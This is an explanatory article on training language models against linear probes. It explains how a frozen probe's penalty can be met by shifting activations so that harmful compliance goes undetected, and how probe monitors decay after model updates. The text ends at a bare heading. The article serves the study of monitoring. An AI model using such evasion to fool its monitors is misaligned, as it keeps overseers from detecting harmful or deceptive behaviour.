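# Fine-tuning language models with a penalty on probe detection

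## Probes, the penalty term and what the experiments measure

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and estimates whether a concept such as harmfulness or dishonesty is present in the text the model is processing. Developers mostly use probes as monitors, which flag high scores without changing the model. In fine-tuning with a probe penalty, the developer adds the probe's score to the loss, the number that training reduces, so that training changes the model to lower the score.

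Ordinary training grades only a model's text, which can look good for bad reasons, for instance because the model has learned what its graders approve of. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, therefore tests whether an objective on the model's internals is harder to satisfy superficially. Such training may lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour, an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For this reason, some researchers argue that nobody should train on internals.

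### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Both parts of a layer take their input from the stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

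From here on, "activation" means this vector for one token at one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers. A 200-token answer from this model therefore produces 6,400 activations, and a probe typically uses the 200 from a single layer.

### How a linear probe comes about

A linear probe gives an activation h the score

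z = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe flags the concept when z passes a threshold.

To fit a probe, the experimenter collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model, saves the activations at the chosen layer, and adjusts w and b until the two groups score differently. The language model does not change. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which fits probes to catch sabotage and deception, minimises the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)), with y = +1 for falsehoods and y = −1 for the rest. The loss is close to zero when z is large in magnitude and has the same sign as y, and it grows steadily as z moves in the wrong direction.

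Probes do not need much training data. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fit each probe on 500 replies and average the activations over each reply, so each reply gives one example. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers use 750 harmful and 750 benign completions and give every token the label of its whole completion, so even a "the" inside a harmful answer counts as a harmful example. Running a probe takes little extra compute, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. This is much of the appeal for Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), whose findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini.

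The expectation that a flat boundary will be enough comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list many concepts for which researchers have found such directions and several for which they have not. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle. They argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

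Many different weight vectors w can make a good probe for the same concept. When Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on ten separate samples of the same data, the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A penalty built on one probe may therefore not have the same effect on the others.

### What LoRA changes

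Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data or a new loss. The experiments here mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make this cheap. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with

W₀ + BA

and training adjusts only B and A. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, rank 64 means about 524,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the fine-tuned model is at first identical to the original, and afterwards the developer can add BA into W₀ and run the model at its old speed.

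The ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments used rank-64 adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of every layer, which allowed fine-tuning to change the model's activations considerably.

### The objective and its two forms

The general objective is

total loss = L_keep + λ · L_probe

L_probe increases with the probe's score, and λ sets its weight. L_keep represents whatever else the developer wants from the model. It can be a task loss, such as next-token prediction on some text, or a KL anchor, which keeps the fine-tuned model's output probabilities close to the original model's.

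Wehner and Fritz use a task loss and a probability penalty:

loss = L_LM + λ · p(h), with p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

L_LM is the next-token loss, h is the average activation over a training batch, and p(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. Since p(h) lies between 0 and 1, the penalty adds at most 1 to the loss at the paper's setting of λ = 1. The two terms conflict by design. The training text consists of toxic online comments, and minimizing L_LM trains the model to predict them, while the penalty is meant to stop the model from becoming more toxic in the process.

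*Alignment via Training Against Probes* has no task loss. At each step the current model writes answers to harmful and benign prompts (on-policy completions, as opposed to text from a fixed dataset), and the penalty applies to every token of those answers:

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL anchor

This is a hinge penalty. A token with z = 2 has a penalty of 3, a token with z = 0 has a penalty of 1, and a token with z at or below −1 has no penalty and contributes no gradient. The probability penalty also flattens out at low scores but never reaches zero. The difference may matter little in practice. When the same researchers replaced the hinge with a cross-entropy loss, which still penalizes scores below −1, the trade-off between safety and capability was nearly the same, though they tested this only with probes that they refitted during training.

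In this version the weight β multiplies the anchor. The researchers set β to 16 for Mistral 7B and to 4 for a copy of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed. Dividing the whole loss by β gives the general form, with λ equal to 1/16 for Mistral and 1/4 for Llama.

The anchor compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, p₀, with those of the fine-tuned model, p. It sums p₀ · log(p₀/p) over the vocabulary, which gives zero when the two distributions match. The researchers compute it only on benign instruction-following exchanges, so it does not keep the model close to its original answers to harmful requests. It constrains only outputs, so activations in the middle of the network can change a lot without increasing it, provided that later layers compensate.

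A model update changes only A and B, while the original weights W₀ and the probe's w and b stay fixed. The training code computes the penalty's gradient through the probe, working out how the penalty depends on h and then how h depends on each entry of A and B. The next section covers the direction in which this moves the activations. The probe has to stay fixed in this step because, if training on the same loss could also change w and b, the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to lower b until the probe flagged nothing.

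For harmfulness, *Alignment via Training Against Probes* applies the probe at layer 19. The activation there depends only on the layers up to that point, so adapters in later layers get no gradient from the penalty and are trained only by the anchor.

### What can happen to the model

A falling penalty is compatible with quite different changes in the model.

Fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour, so that a model that used to write instructions for a weapon now declines or gives a harmless answer. Its activations then score low on the probe because the text is no longer harmful.

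Fine-tuning may also lead to evasion, in which the model still complies with a harmful request but its activations move to the side of the boundary that the probe treats as benign. Harmful and benign activations can be as far apart as before, and if they are, a probe with a new w or b would separate them again.

The remaining possibility is that no linear probe can find the concept any more. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's representations, proves that no linear classifier does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same with the concept as without it. The "if" direction follows from convexity, because a linear predictor cannot do better on average than it would if each activation were replaced by the mean of its class. When the two means are equal, the predictor would then give the same output for both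 classes, which is a constant guess.

Two classes of activations can have equal means and still be separable by a non-linear classifier. For example, if benign activations cluster around a centre and harmful ones form a ring around them, the means coincide, but a classifier that measures distance from the centre separates the two perfectly. This is why He, Li and colleagues (2026) test non-linear classifiers after linear erasure in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of medical-image data.

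Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, what a probe can read from its activations, or both. A model may stop helping with harmful requests but still encode harmfulness, which it probably needs to do to recognise which requests to refuse. A developer would be most troubled if the model kept helping with harmful requests as before but a linear probe could no longer detect harmfulness.

### Measurements

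Two statistics describe how well a probe works, and a probe can do very well on one and very badly on the other. The detection rate is the share of positive cases that the probe flags at a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, for example, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5.

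If a probe gives three harmful texts scores of 3, 2 and 1 and three benign texts scores of 0, −1 and −2, the AUROC is 1, and the detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 100%. If every score then falls by 3, the detection rate drops to zero, but the AUROC is still 1 because the order has not changed. Researchers who report only AUROC can therefore miss this kind of evasion, while those who report only the detection rate cannot tell whether the scores shifted or the concept was lost. Wehner and Fritz suspect that something like this shift happened in their runs, where training lowered the scores but seems to have left their order mostly intact.

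It also matters which probe produces the score:

- A frozen probe dates from before fine-tuning and never changes during it.
- An updated probe is one that the experimenter refits to the model's current activations as training goes on, from its previous weights or from scratch.
- A held-out probe also dates from before fine-tuning, but the loss never includes it. It can show whether the model has changed only with respect to the particular w in the penalty. A shift that lowers the scores of many probes at once will carry it along too.
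- A fresh probe, which some papers call a retrained probe, is one that the experimenter fits from scratch on the fine-tuned model, to test whether the concept is still linearly readable.

A fresh probe's AUROC depends on the texts it is trained and tested on. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, the fine-tuned model processes a fixed set of labelled completions, with 250 per class held out for testing, so the result measures how well the probe detects harmfulness in text the model is given. Wehner and Fritz collect activations while the model writes its own replies, which is closer to how a monitor would be used but leaves few positive cases if training has worked.

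A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. He et al. point out that after linear erasure, a probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction on the data used for the erasure, so that score is no evidence about new data. A probe can also fail because of the choice of labels. Lee et al. recount that linear probes on a model trained on Othello games reached only 62–75% accuracy when researchers labelled the pieces black or white, but 99% when they labelled them "mine" or "yours".

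Behaviour needs a score that does not come from the probe. Wehner and Fritz run a separate text classifier over replies to 100 held-out prompts and count the share it rates as toxic. But the same classifier supplied the labels for their probes, so the classifier and the probes may make the same errors. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how far an answer helps with a harmful request. It measures honesty with MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it stated earlier. Garbled text also gets a good (low) StrongREJECT score, so the researchers also sort the answers into categories, counting refusals and disrupted text separately.

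Capability tests check for that last problem. Wehner and Fritz measure perplexity on Wikipedia articles and held-out comments. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* averages accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions) and compares the average with the original model's. It uses only 100 items for two of these tests, which gives each a standard error of five percentage points at 50% accuracy, so small losses could easily go unnoticed.

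The table sets out what each measurement would show in the clearest version of each case.

| What happened | Score of the probe in the loss | Fresh probe's AUROC | Behaviour score | Capability tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour changed, concept still readable | falls | high | improves | steady |
| Evasion, concept still readable | falls | high | no change | steady |
| Evasion, concept no longer linearly readable | falls | near 0.5 | no change | steady |
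| Behaviour changed, concept no longer linearly readable | falls | near 0.5 | improves | steady |
| General damage to the model | falls | high or low | improves, through garbled text | fall |

The score that training pushes down is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. A fresh probe shows whether a concept is readable, but its result is the same for reformed behaviour and evasion. The behaviour score separates those two where text reveals the behaviour. Text may not reveal deception, which is one of the main reasons for penalizing internals.

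## What the gradient of a frozen probe asks of the model

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the loss, so the gradient of a probe penalty shows which changes to the model would reduce the penalty. With a frozen linear probe, the model can bring the penalty close to zero by adding the same vector to every activation, harmful or benign. This leaves the two groups as far apart as before, so a new probe can still separate them.

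### The gradient for one activation

If an activation h moves by a vector δ, the score z = w·h + b moves by w·δ. The gradient of z with respect to h is therefore w, wherever h happens to be. By the chain rule, the gradient of a penalty is its slope with respect to z, multiplied by w:

- hinge penalty, max(0, 1 + z): w if z is above −1, zero if z is below −1
- probability penalty, λ · p(h): λ · p(h) · (1 − p(h)) · w
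- cross-entropy penalty, −log(1 − p(h)): p(h) · w

With λ = 1, the factors in front of w are:

| Score z | Hinge | Probability | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

At z = 5, where the probe is almost certain, the probability penalty's gradient is less than 3% of what it is at the threshold, so the worst text gets hardly any correction. The cross-entropy penalty doesn't have this problem. It keeps pushing tokens that already score low, but only weakly, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives the weakness of this push as the likely reason it performed so much like the hinge.

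The factor sets only the size of the push. The direction is w for every token.

The penalty that Wehner and Fritz use applies the probe to the average activation of a batch. In a batch of n tokens, every token, whether a slur or a comma, therefore gets the same gradient, λ · p(h) · (1 − p(h)) · w / n. With the hinge, tokens that already score below −1 get no gradient, and most of the gradient comes from harmful text.

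### A worked example

Suppose that harmful tokens have normally distributed scores with mean 2 and benign tokens have mean −2, both with standard deviation 1, and that the probe flags scores above 0. Now add the vector

δ = −4w / (w·w)

to every activation. Every score falls by exactly 4.

| | Before | After the shift | After the shift, threshold moved to −4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score, harmful | 2 | −2 | −2 |
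| Mean score, benign | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| Detection rate | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Benign tokens flagged | 2.3% | almost none | 2.3% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Mean hinge penalty, harmful | 3.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The penalty on harmful tokens has fallen by 97%, and 84% of those tokens now score below −1 and contribute no gradient, so the loss can drive little further change. Yet the arrangement of the two groups hasn't changed, and lowering the threshold by 4 restores the probe completely.

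This δ is the shortest vector that works, but any δ with w·δ = −4 lowers the scores by the same amount. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, that condition leaves δ free to vary in 4,095 dimensions.

### From activations to weights

The optimizer changes weights, and each change moves the activations of many texts at once. The simplest case is a bias, a constant vector that a layer adds to its output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a fixed vector to activations is equivalent to changing a bias. The penalty's gradient for a bias at the probed layer is the sum of the gradients for all tokens, which is a multiple of w. One step of gradient descent on the bias therefore moves every activation by the same amount along −w.

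LoRA adapters have no bias, but their first step does something similar. Take an adapter BA on the last matrix that writes into the stream before the probe. Because B starts at zero, the first step changes only B. Under plain gradient descent with step size η and the hinge penalty averaged over n tokens, a token whose input to this matrix is x then moves by

−(η/n) · S(x) · w, where S(x) is the sum of (Ax_t)·(Ax) over all penalized tokens t.

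So all movement is along w, and how far a token moves depends on how closely its input resembles the inputs of the penalized tokens. If the inputs to this matrix share a large component, benign tokens move nearly as far as harmful ones. Real updates don't follow this pattern exactly, because later steps also change A, adapters in earlier layers act through the layers in between, and the AdamW optimizer used in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments rescales each entry of the gradient.

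Whether adapters add something close to a constant is an empirical question. A rank-1 adapter can add only one fixed direction, with a weight that depends on the input, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out. Higher-rank adapters can add different directions for different inputs, but may not. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as consistently choosing the risky or the safe option. They compared the vectors an adapter added to 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value.

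The absolute value hides the sign, and the lengths could differ, so this shows a common direction more than a constant shift. But when the researchers replaced the adapter with a constant vector, the vector reproduced part of the trained behaviour, though less reliably. Although none of these tasks involved a probe, they suggest that LoRA can easily learn a common shift.

### Why a KL anchor need not stop the shift

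A common shift moves benign activations too, and the anchor does cover benign text. One might expect it to hold the model in place.

At the start it has no effect at all. The fine-tuned model is still identical to the original, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is zero. The probe penalty meanwhile has its full slope. For a small shift δ, the anchor's cost is approximately

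½ · δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the next-token probabilities react to a small change of h in each direction. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, uses this expansion to measure what noise in the activations costs. The cost grows with the square of the shift, while the penalty falls in proportion to it. A small enough shift therefore always pays, whatever the weight β, and a larger β only makes the best shift smaller.

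Training can use the free dimensions to pick a δ that lowers the score and barely affects the output. If F is invertible, lowering all scores by c changes the output by at least c² / (2 · wᵀF⁻¹w). This minimum is small whenever w has a sizeable component in a direction to which the output is insensitive. There may be many such directions. In Mistral 7B, Bell found that 128 directions accounted for more than 99% of the measured sensitivity at a middle layer, but this figure comes from only 200 samples, which could not have revealed more than 200 directions. In GPT-2 Small, with 2,000 samples, 128 directions accounted for only 56%.

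This calculation also assumes that the later layers stay fixed, but fine-tuning changes them too. If a later matrix W receives h + δ instead of h, its output changes by the constant Wδ, and an adapter that subtracts roughly Wδ cancels the effect. The cancellation is not exact, because transformers normalize the stream before each matrix and adapters can only approximate a constant. But the anchor still trains the later layers to cancel the shift, since doing so lowers the KL divergence without raising the probe's score.

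Bell saw a related kind of compensation in an experiment on GPT-2 Small. The training loss included a KL anchor and a penalty meant to shrink the differences between prompts only along output-insensitive directions. Instead, the model shrank all differences by about the same factor, 0.83 at the strongest setting, and their proportions stayed the same to within 2%. Bell attributes this to a symmetry in which the output matrix can grow to offset shrinking activations, leaving the outputs, and therefore the KL term, unchanged. This is weak support for compensation in the case of a probe, because the experiment concerns rescaling, not shifts, and the model predicted text very badly throughout, with a perplexity of about 1,330 even without the penalty.

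Some evidence points the other way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics and found that their activations had shifted in a consistent direction even on random web text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift. An anchor on benign text might likewise remove most of a shift caused by a probe penalty. However, removing the shift in those models improved their predictions on unrelated text, so ordinary training on such text tended to remove it. A shift that later layers cancel would not worsen predictions in this way.

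### Several probes at once

A natural remedy is to penalize several probes with different weight vectors w₁, …, w_K. To lower the scores by c₁, …, c_K, a common shift must satisfy K equations:

w_k·δ = −c_k for k = 1, …, K

If the weight vectors are linearly independent, these equations always have a solution. Stacking the vectors as the rows of a matrix M and the numbers c_k in a column c, the shortest one is

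δ = −Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹c

With 16 linear probes on a stream of 4,096 numbers, this still leaves 4,080 dimensions free.

Adding probes makes the shift longer, but not by much if the probes are similar. Suppose K weight vectors of length 1 all have cosine similarity ρ with one another, and every score has to fall by the same amount. The shortest shift is then √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)) times as long as for one probe. For ten probes with ρ = 0.25, the average similarity among Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes, the factor is 1.75. At that similarity, the factor never exceeds 2, however many probes the developer adds.

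When all the probes detect the same concept, a single shift of the activations can lower all their scores even if the probes are not linearly independent. Let m_H and m_B be the mean activations on harmful and benign text. A probe that works at all will normally score m_H above m_B, so moving every activation by −(m_H − m_B) lowers its score. This shift moves the harmful mean to where the benign mean was, so every linear probe now gives it the old benign score, including held-out probes that were never in the loss. A fall in the held-out probes' scores is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped representing the concept.

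This second argument doesn't cover the sets of probes, or polytopes, that the ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers also tried. In a polytope, each harmful token needs to trigger only one of the K probes, and some probes may give the harmful mean a lower score than the benign mean. The equations above still apply to linear polytopes. The gradient on a token that violates several margins is the sum of the corresponding vectors w_k.

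### What a fresh probe can find

If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector δ, a new probe with weights w and bias b − w·δ gives every text the same score as before. Its AUROC and detection rate therefore equal those of the original probe on the original model.

In practice, fine-tuning will not produce a perfectly common shift. In that case, by the equal-means theorem from *LEACE*, a fresh linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if m_H = m_B.

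The logistic loss shows why a fresh probe can beat a constant guess whenever the means differ. Let q be the share of harmful examples. The best constant guess assigns every text the probability q and has w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w at that point is

−q(1 − q)(m_H − m_B)

If the means differ, this is not zero, and a small step of w towards m_H − m_B gives a lower loss than any constant guess.

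Shifting the harmful and benign activations by the same amount doesn't change the difference between their means, m_H − m_B. To make a newly trained probe fail, fine-tuning would have to move the harmful activations relative to the benign ones by exactly −(m_H − m_B), in every coordinate. The penalty doesn't reward this. It depends on activations only through w·h, so moving the means perpendicular to w doesn't change it.

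However, a selective shift, in which only the harmful activations move along −w, would lower the penalty just as much. An anchor on benign text could even make this shift more likely, since it leaves benign activations alone. The shift would bring the two groups together along w, and it could make their means coincide if m_H − m_B were parallel to w. Most probes are unlikely to meet that condition. Ten weight vectors with an average pairwise similarity of 0.25 have an average cosine similarity of at most 0.57 with any single direction, including m_H − m_B. For a probe at 0.57, removing the whole component along w would leave 82% of the length of m_H − m_B for a fresh probe to use.

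Removing a concept linearly is not difficult, but a frozen probe's gradient doesn't push the model toward the change that would do it. For a concept with two classes, that change is along a single direction. When *LEACE* removed gender from the final-layer vectors of the language model BERT, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The theorem is also weaker than it may sound. If the means differ, a fresh probe is guaranteed only to do better than a constant guess, and the margin may be negligible if the difference is tiny compared with the spread. He and colleagues point out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the means are equal. Suppose all benign texts score 0, while 90% of harmful texts score 1 and the rest score −9. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. If the means are equal in every direction, a probe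 fitted with the logistic loss would not find this score and would instead give every text the same score.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument depends on the probe being linear. A non-linear probe's gradient points in different directions for different activations, so there may be no single shift that lowers the probe's score on all of them. In the earlier example of a harmful ring around a benign cluster, the gradient of a probe that measures distance from the centre pushes every harmful activation inwards. Moving the whole ring sideways brings some points closer to the centre and takes others further away. Only contracting the ring would help, and that would destroy the pattern the probe detects. Fine-tuning against a linear probe might also leave the means equal and the concept readable only by a non-linear classifier. *LEACE* does not establish whether gradient-based training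 would find such encodings.

The argument also applies to only one layer. A constant added at layer 19 passes through later normalization and non-linear functions, which can affect harmful and benign text differently. The mean difference may therefore change at layer 25 even if it does not change at layer 19. Checking this requires fitting fresh probes at several layers.

Finally, the model could satisfy the penalty by behaving better, but the gradient gives it little direct push to do so. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, the model first writes an answer, and the penalty then applies to the activations on that text. No gradient passes through the discrete choice of tokens, so the penalty changes how the model represents the words it wrote without directly training it to write different ones. In Wehner and Fritz's version, the training text is fixed and the task loss rewards predicting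 toxic comments.

Behaviour can still change indirectly. Adding a constant vector to activations, known as activation steering, is also a standard way to alter what a model does, and Wang and colleagues found that such vectors could make Gemma favour risky or safe options. A shift away from "harmful" might therefore make the answers less harmful, unless later layers cancel it. The anchor pushes them to cancel it only on benign text, and the gradient cannot show whether the same adjustment carries over to harmful requests. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments with frozen probes, both harmful and benign activations shifted along −w, which moved the harmful ones to the benign side of the boundary, but much of the harmful compliance remained.

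## How far a frozen probe decays when training does not target it

Any further training changes a model's activations, even when the loss does not include a probe. A frozen probe keeps the weights that suited the original model, so it may work less well afterwards. When a penalized probe collapses, an experimenter therefore needs to know how much of the collapse ordinary training would have caused. In tests without a penalty, the loss in performance ranges from none to a fall to chance.

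### Fixed thresholds on updated models

Shire and Kim measured this decay in probes for harmful prompts. They used pairs of public models in which the second is an update of the first, such as a base model and its chat version, or two successive releases. They fitted a linear probe on the older model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then scored the same prompts on the newer model with the same probe and threshold.

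In 18 such tests, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled ten times and fell by more than half once. AUROC never moved by more than 0.006. Five of the tests are shown here, with ratios averaged over random splits of the benign prompts:

| Update | Benign prompts flagged, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
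| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised to preference-tuned | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Mistral did not train version 0.2 against this probe, yet the last row looks just like evasion, with the detection rate halving while AUROC hardly changes. The release also changed the model's position encoding and attention window, so the new weights may not be the only cause of the drop.

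In the ten tests where false alarms at least doubled, probe scores and the detection rate both rose. Ordinary drift can therefore hide part of a penalty's effect as easily as exaggerate it.

A common shift of all activations explains only some of these changes. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the new false-alarm rates from the old scores, first by correcting only the mean of the benign scores and then by correcting their spread as well. In 22 combinations of update and layer where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, correcting the mean alone reproduced the new rate to within that factor in 9 cases, and correcting both the mean and the spread did so in 17.

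How far a frozen probe decays seems to depend on the starting model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probe directions from three successive post-training stages of Olmo models had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the direction from the base model. In a penalty experiment, the probe direction may therefore drift less for reasons unrelated to the penalty if training starts from a chat model rather than a base model.

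The drift also depends on the training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model with LoRA for 25, 100 or 400 steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised the detection rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, raised it by 27 points after 25 steps, 11 after 100 and 19 after 400. With the safety data, benign activations moved on average almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, with a cosine of about 0.04, but far enough that many benign prompts crossed the threshold. Since the drift doesn't grow steadily with training, a control that stops at a different step could be badly misleading.

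### When AUROC falls as well

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found much larger drops in AUROC. Duan fitted probes for four concepts on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests and ended below 0.70 in 14%. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision without further training, caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only 2% of tests. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests of probes for personal information, compared with 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from safe ones that only sound alarming.

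Part of the disagreement may come from where the probes take their activations. Duan used the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, while Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared similar positions for probes that detect a text's authorship. Probes on the text's own tokens transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss. At the last position, even probes fitted and tested on the post-trained model did worse than those fitted and tested on the base model, on at least one set of texts in four of six model families.

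Penalty experiments usually apply the probe to the model's responses, where drift could be even greater. In a small comparison of 12 cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

### Rotation or loss of information

A frozen probe can fail because the concept has moved to a different direction or because the activations no longer contain it. One way to tell which is to fit a fresh probe and measure how much accuracy it recovers.

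Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this decay in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, using public checkpoints of an Olmo 3 7B model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning on code. Each test prompt lists names paired with one-word tasks, adds some distracting words and then asks for the task that belongs to one name. A linear probe predicts the right task from the activation at the end of the question. During training, the accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

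Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against splitting the frozen probe's loss of 0.150 into 0.072 of lost information and 0.078 of rotation. For example, suppose a model stores a concept in two separate coordinates and the frozen probe uses only the first. If training erases the first coordinate, the frozen probe falls to chance, while a fresh probe uses the second and works about as well as before. The gap between the two probes is then large even though nothing has rotated and the model has lost one of its two copies of the concept.

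The fresh probe may also have declined without any loss of information, because the concept became harder to learn from a limited number of examples or now needs a non-linear classifier. In another measurement in the same paper, a refitted probe showed no clear trend over 2,400 training steps, although the model's task accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510.

Measuring the rotation directly does not settle the matter. If two classes form equal round Gaussian clouds whose means are d standard deviations apart, a probe along the line between the means has

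AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line then rotates by an angle θ and the probe stays where it is, d shrinks to d · cos θ. An AUROC of 0.93 would fall to 0.89 at 35° and 0.77 at 60°.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found rotations of 30° to 35° after developers had trained four base models on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The AUROC of frozen harmfulness probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, which does not affect the score. The distilled models also separated the two classes slightly better than the base models, which offset some of the loss.

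Such improvements make fresh probes harder to use as a benchmark. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), fresh probes for truth made fewer errors on post-trained OLMo 3 models than on the base models, regardless of the number of training labels. Even if a fresh probe works as well on a penalized model as on the original, the penalty might have reduced the probe's accuracy, because the same training without the penalty could have made the concept easier to detect.

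### Restoring a probe without labels

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the most complete decay. Dingeto trained small models, with eight layers and 256 numbers per activation, from scratch on stories made from templates. Probes that identified details such as a character's name fell close to chance within 1,500 further training steps, with all three random seeds.

The information was still there. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new models, collected about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map from the new activations h′ back to the old ones h:

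h ≈ A h′ + c

This needs no labels, only the old model and some text. Applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations gives

w·(A h′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

which is itself a linear probe on the new activations. If the mapped probe works, the concept must still be linearly readable. In all nine cases Dingeto tried, some of them between models trained from different seeds, the map restored the accuracy of a probe fitted directly on the new model.

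Dingeto analysed three of these maps in more detail, but only one was between an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it took changes that also stretch or skew the space, in 16 to 64 dimensions. These changes are far more complicated than the common shift that would satisfy a probe penalty, for which the constant c would be enough.

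The method also works on larger models, at least for AUROC. In one set of tests, Duan used it to repair all 111 damaged probes, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. But the method doesn't necessarily repair the threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted such maps by ridge regression, AUROC held up, but the false-alarm rate missed its 1% target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test.

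Ordinary training can also make a concept harder to read, even for a fresh probe. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with extra linear classifiers whose loss kept 64 chosen words readable from its activations. Fresh probes then detected the words with an AUROC of about 0.99. When Dingeto removed the extra loss and continued with next-token prediction, the AUROC of fresh probes fell to about 0.84 within 250 steps and 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level for a model that had never had the extra classifiers. So if a fresh probe fails after training with a penalty, the penalty isn't necessarily what removed the concept.

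### Training that changes what the probe measures

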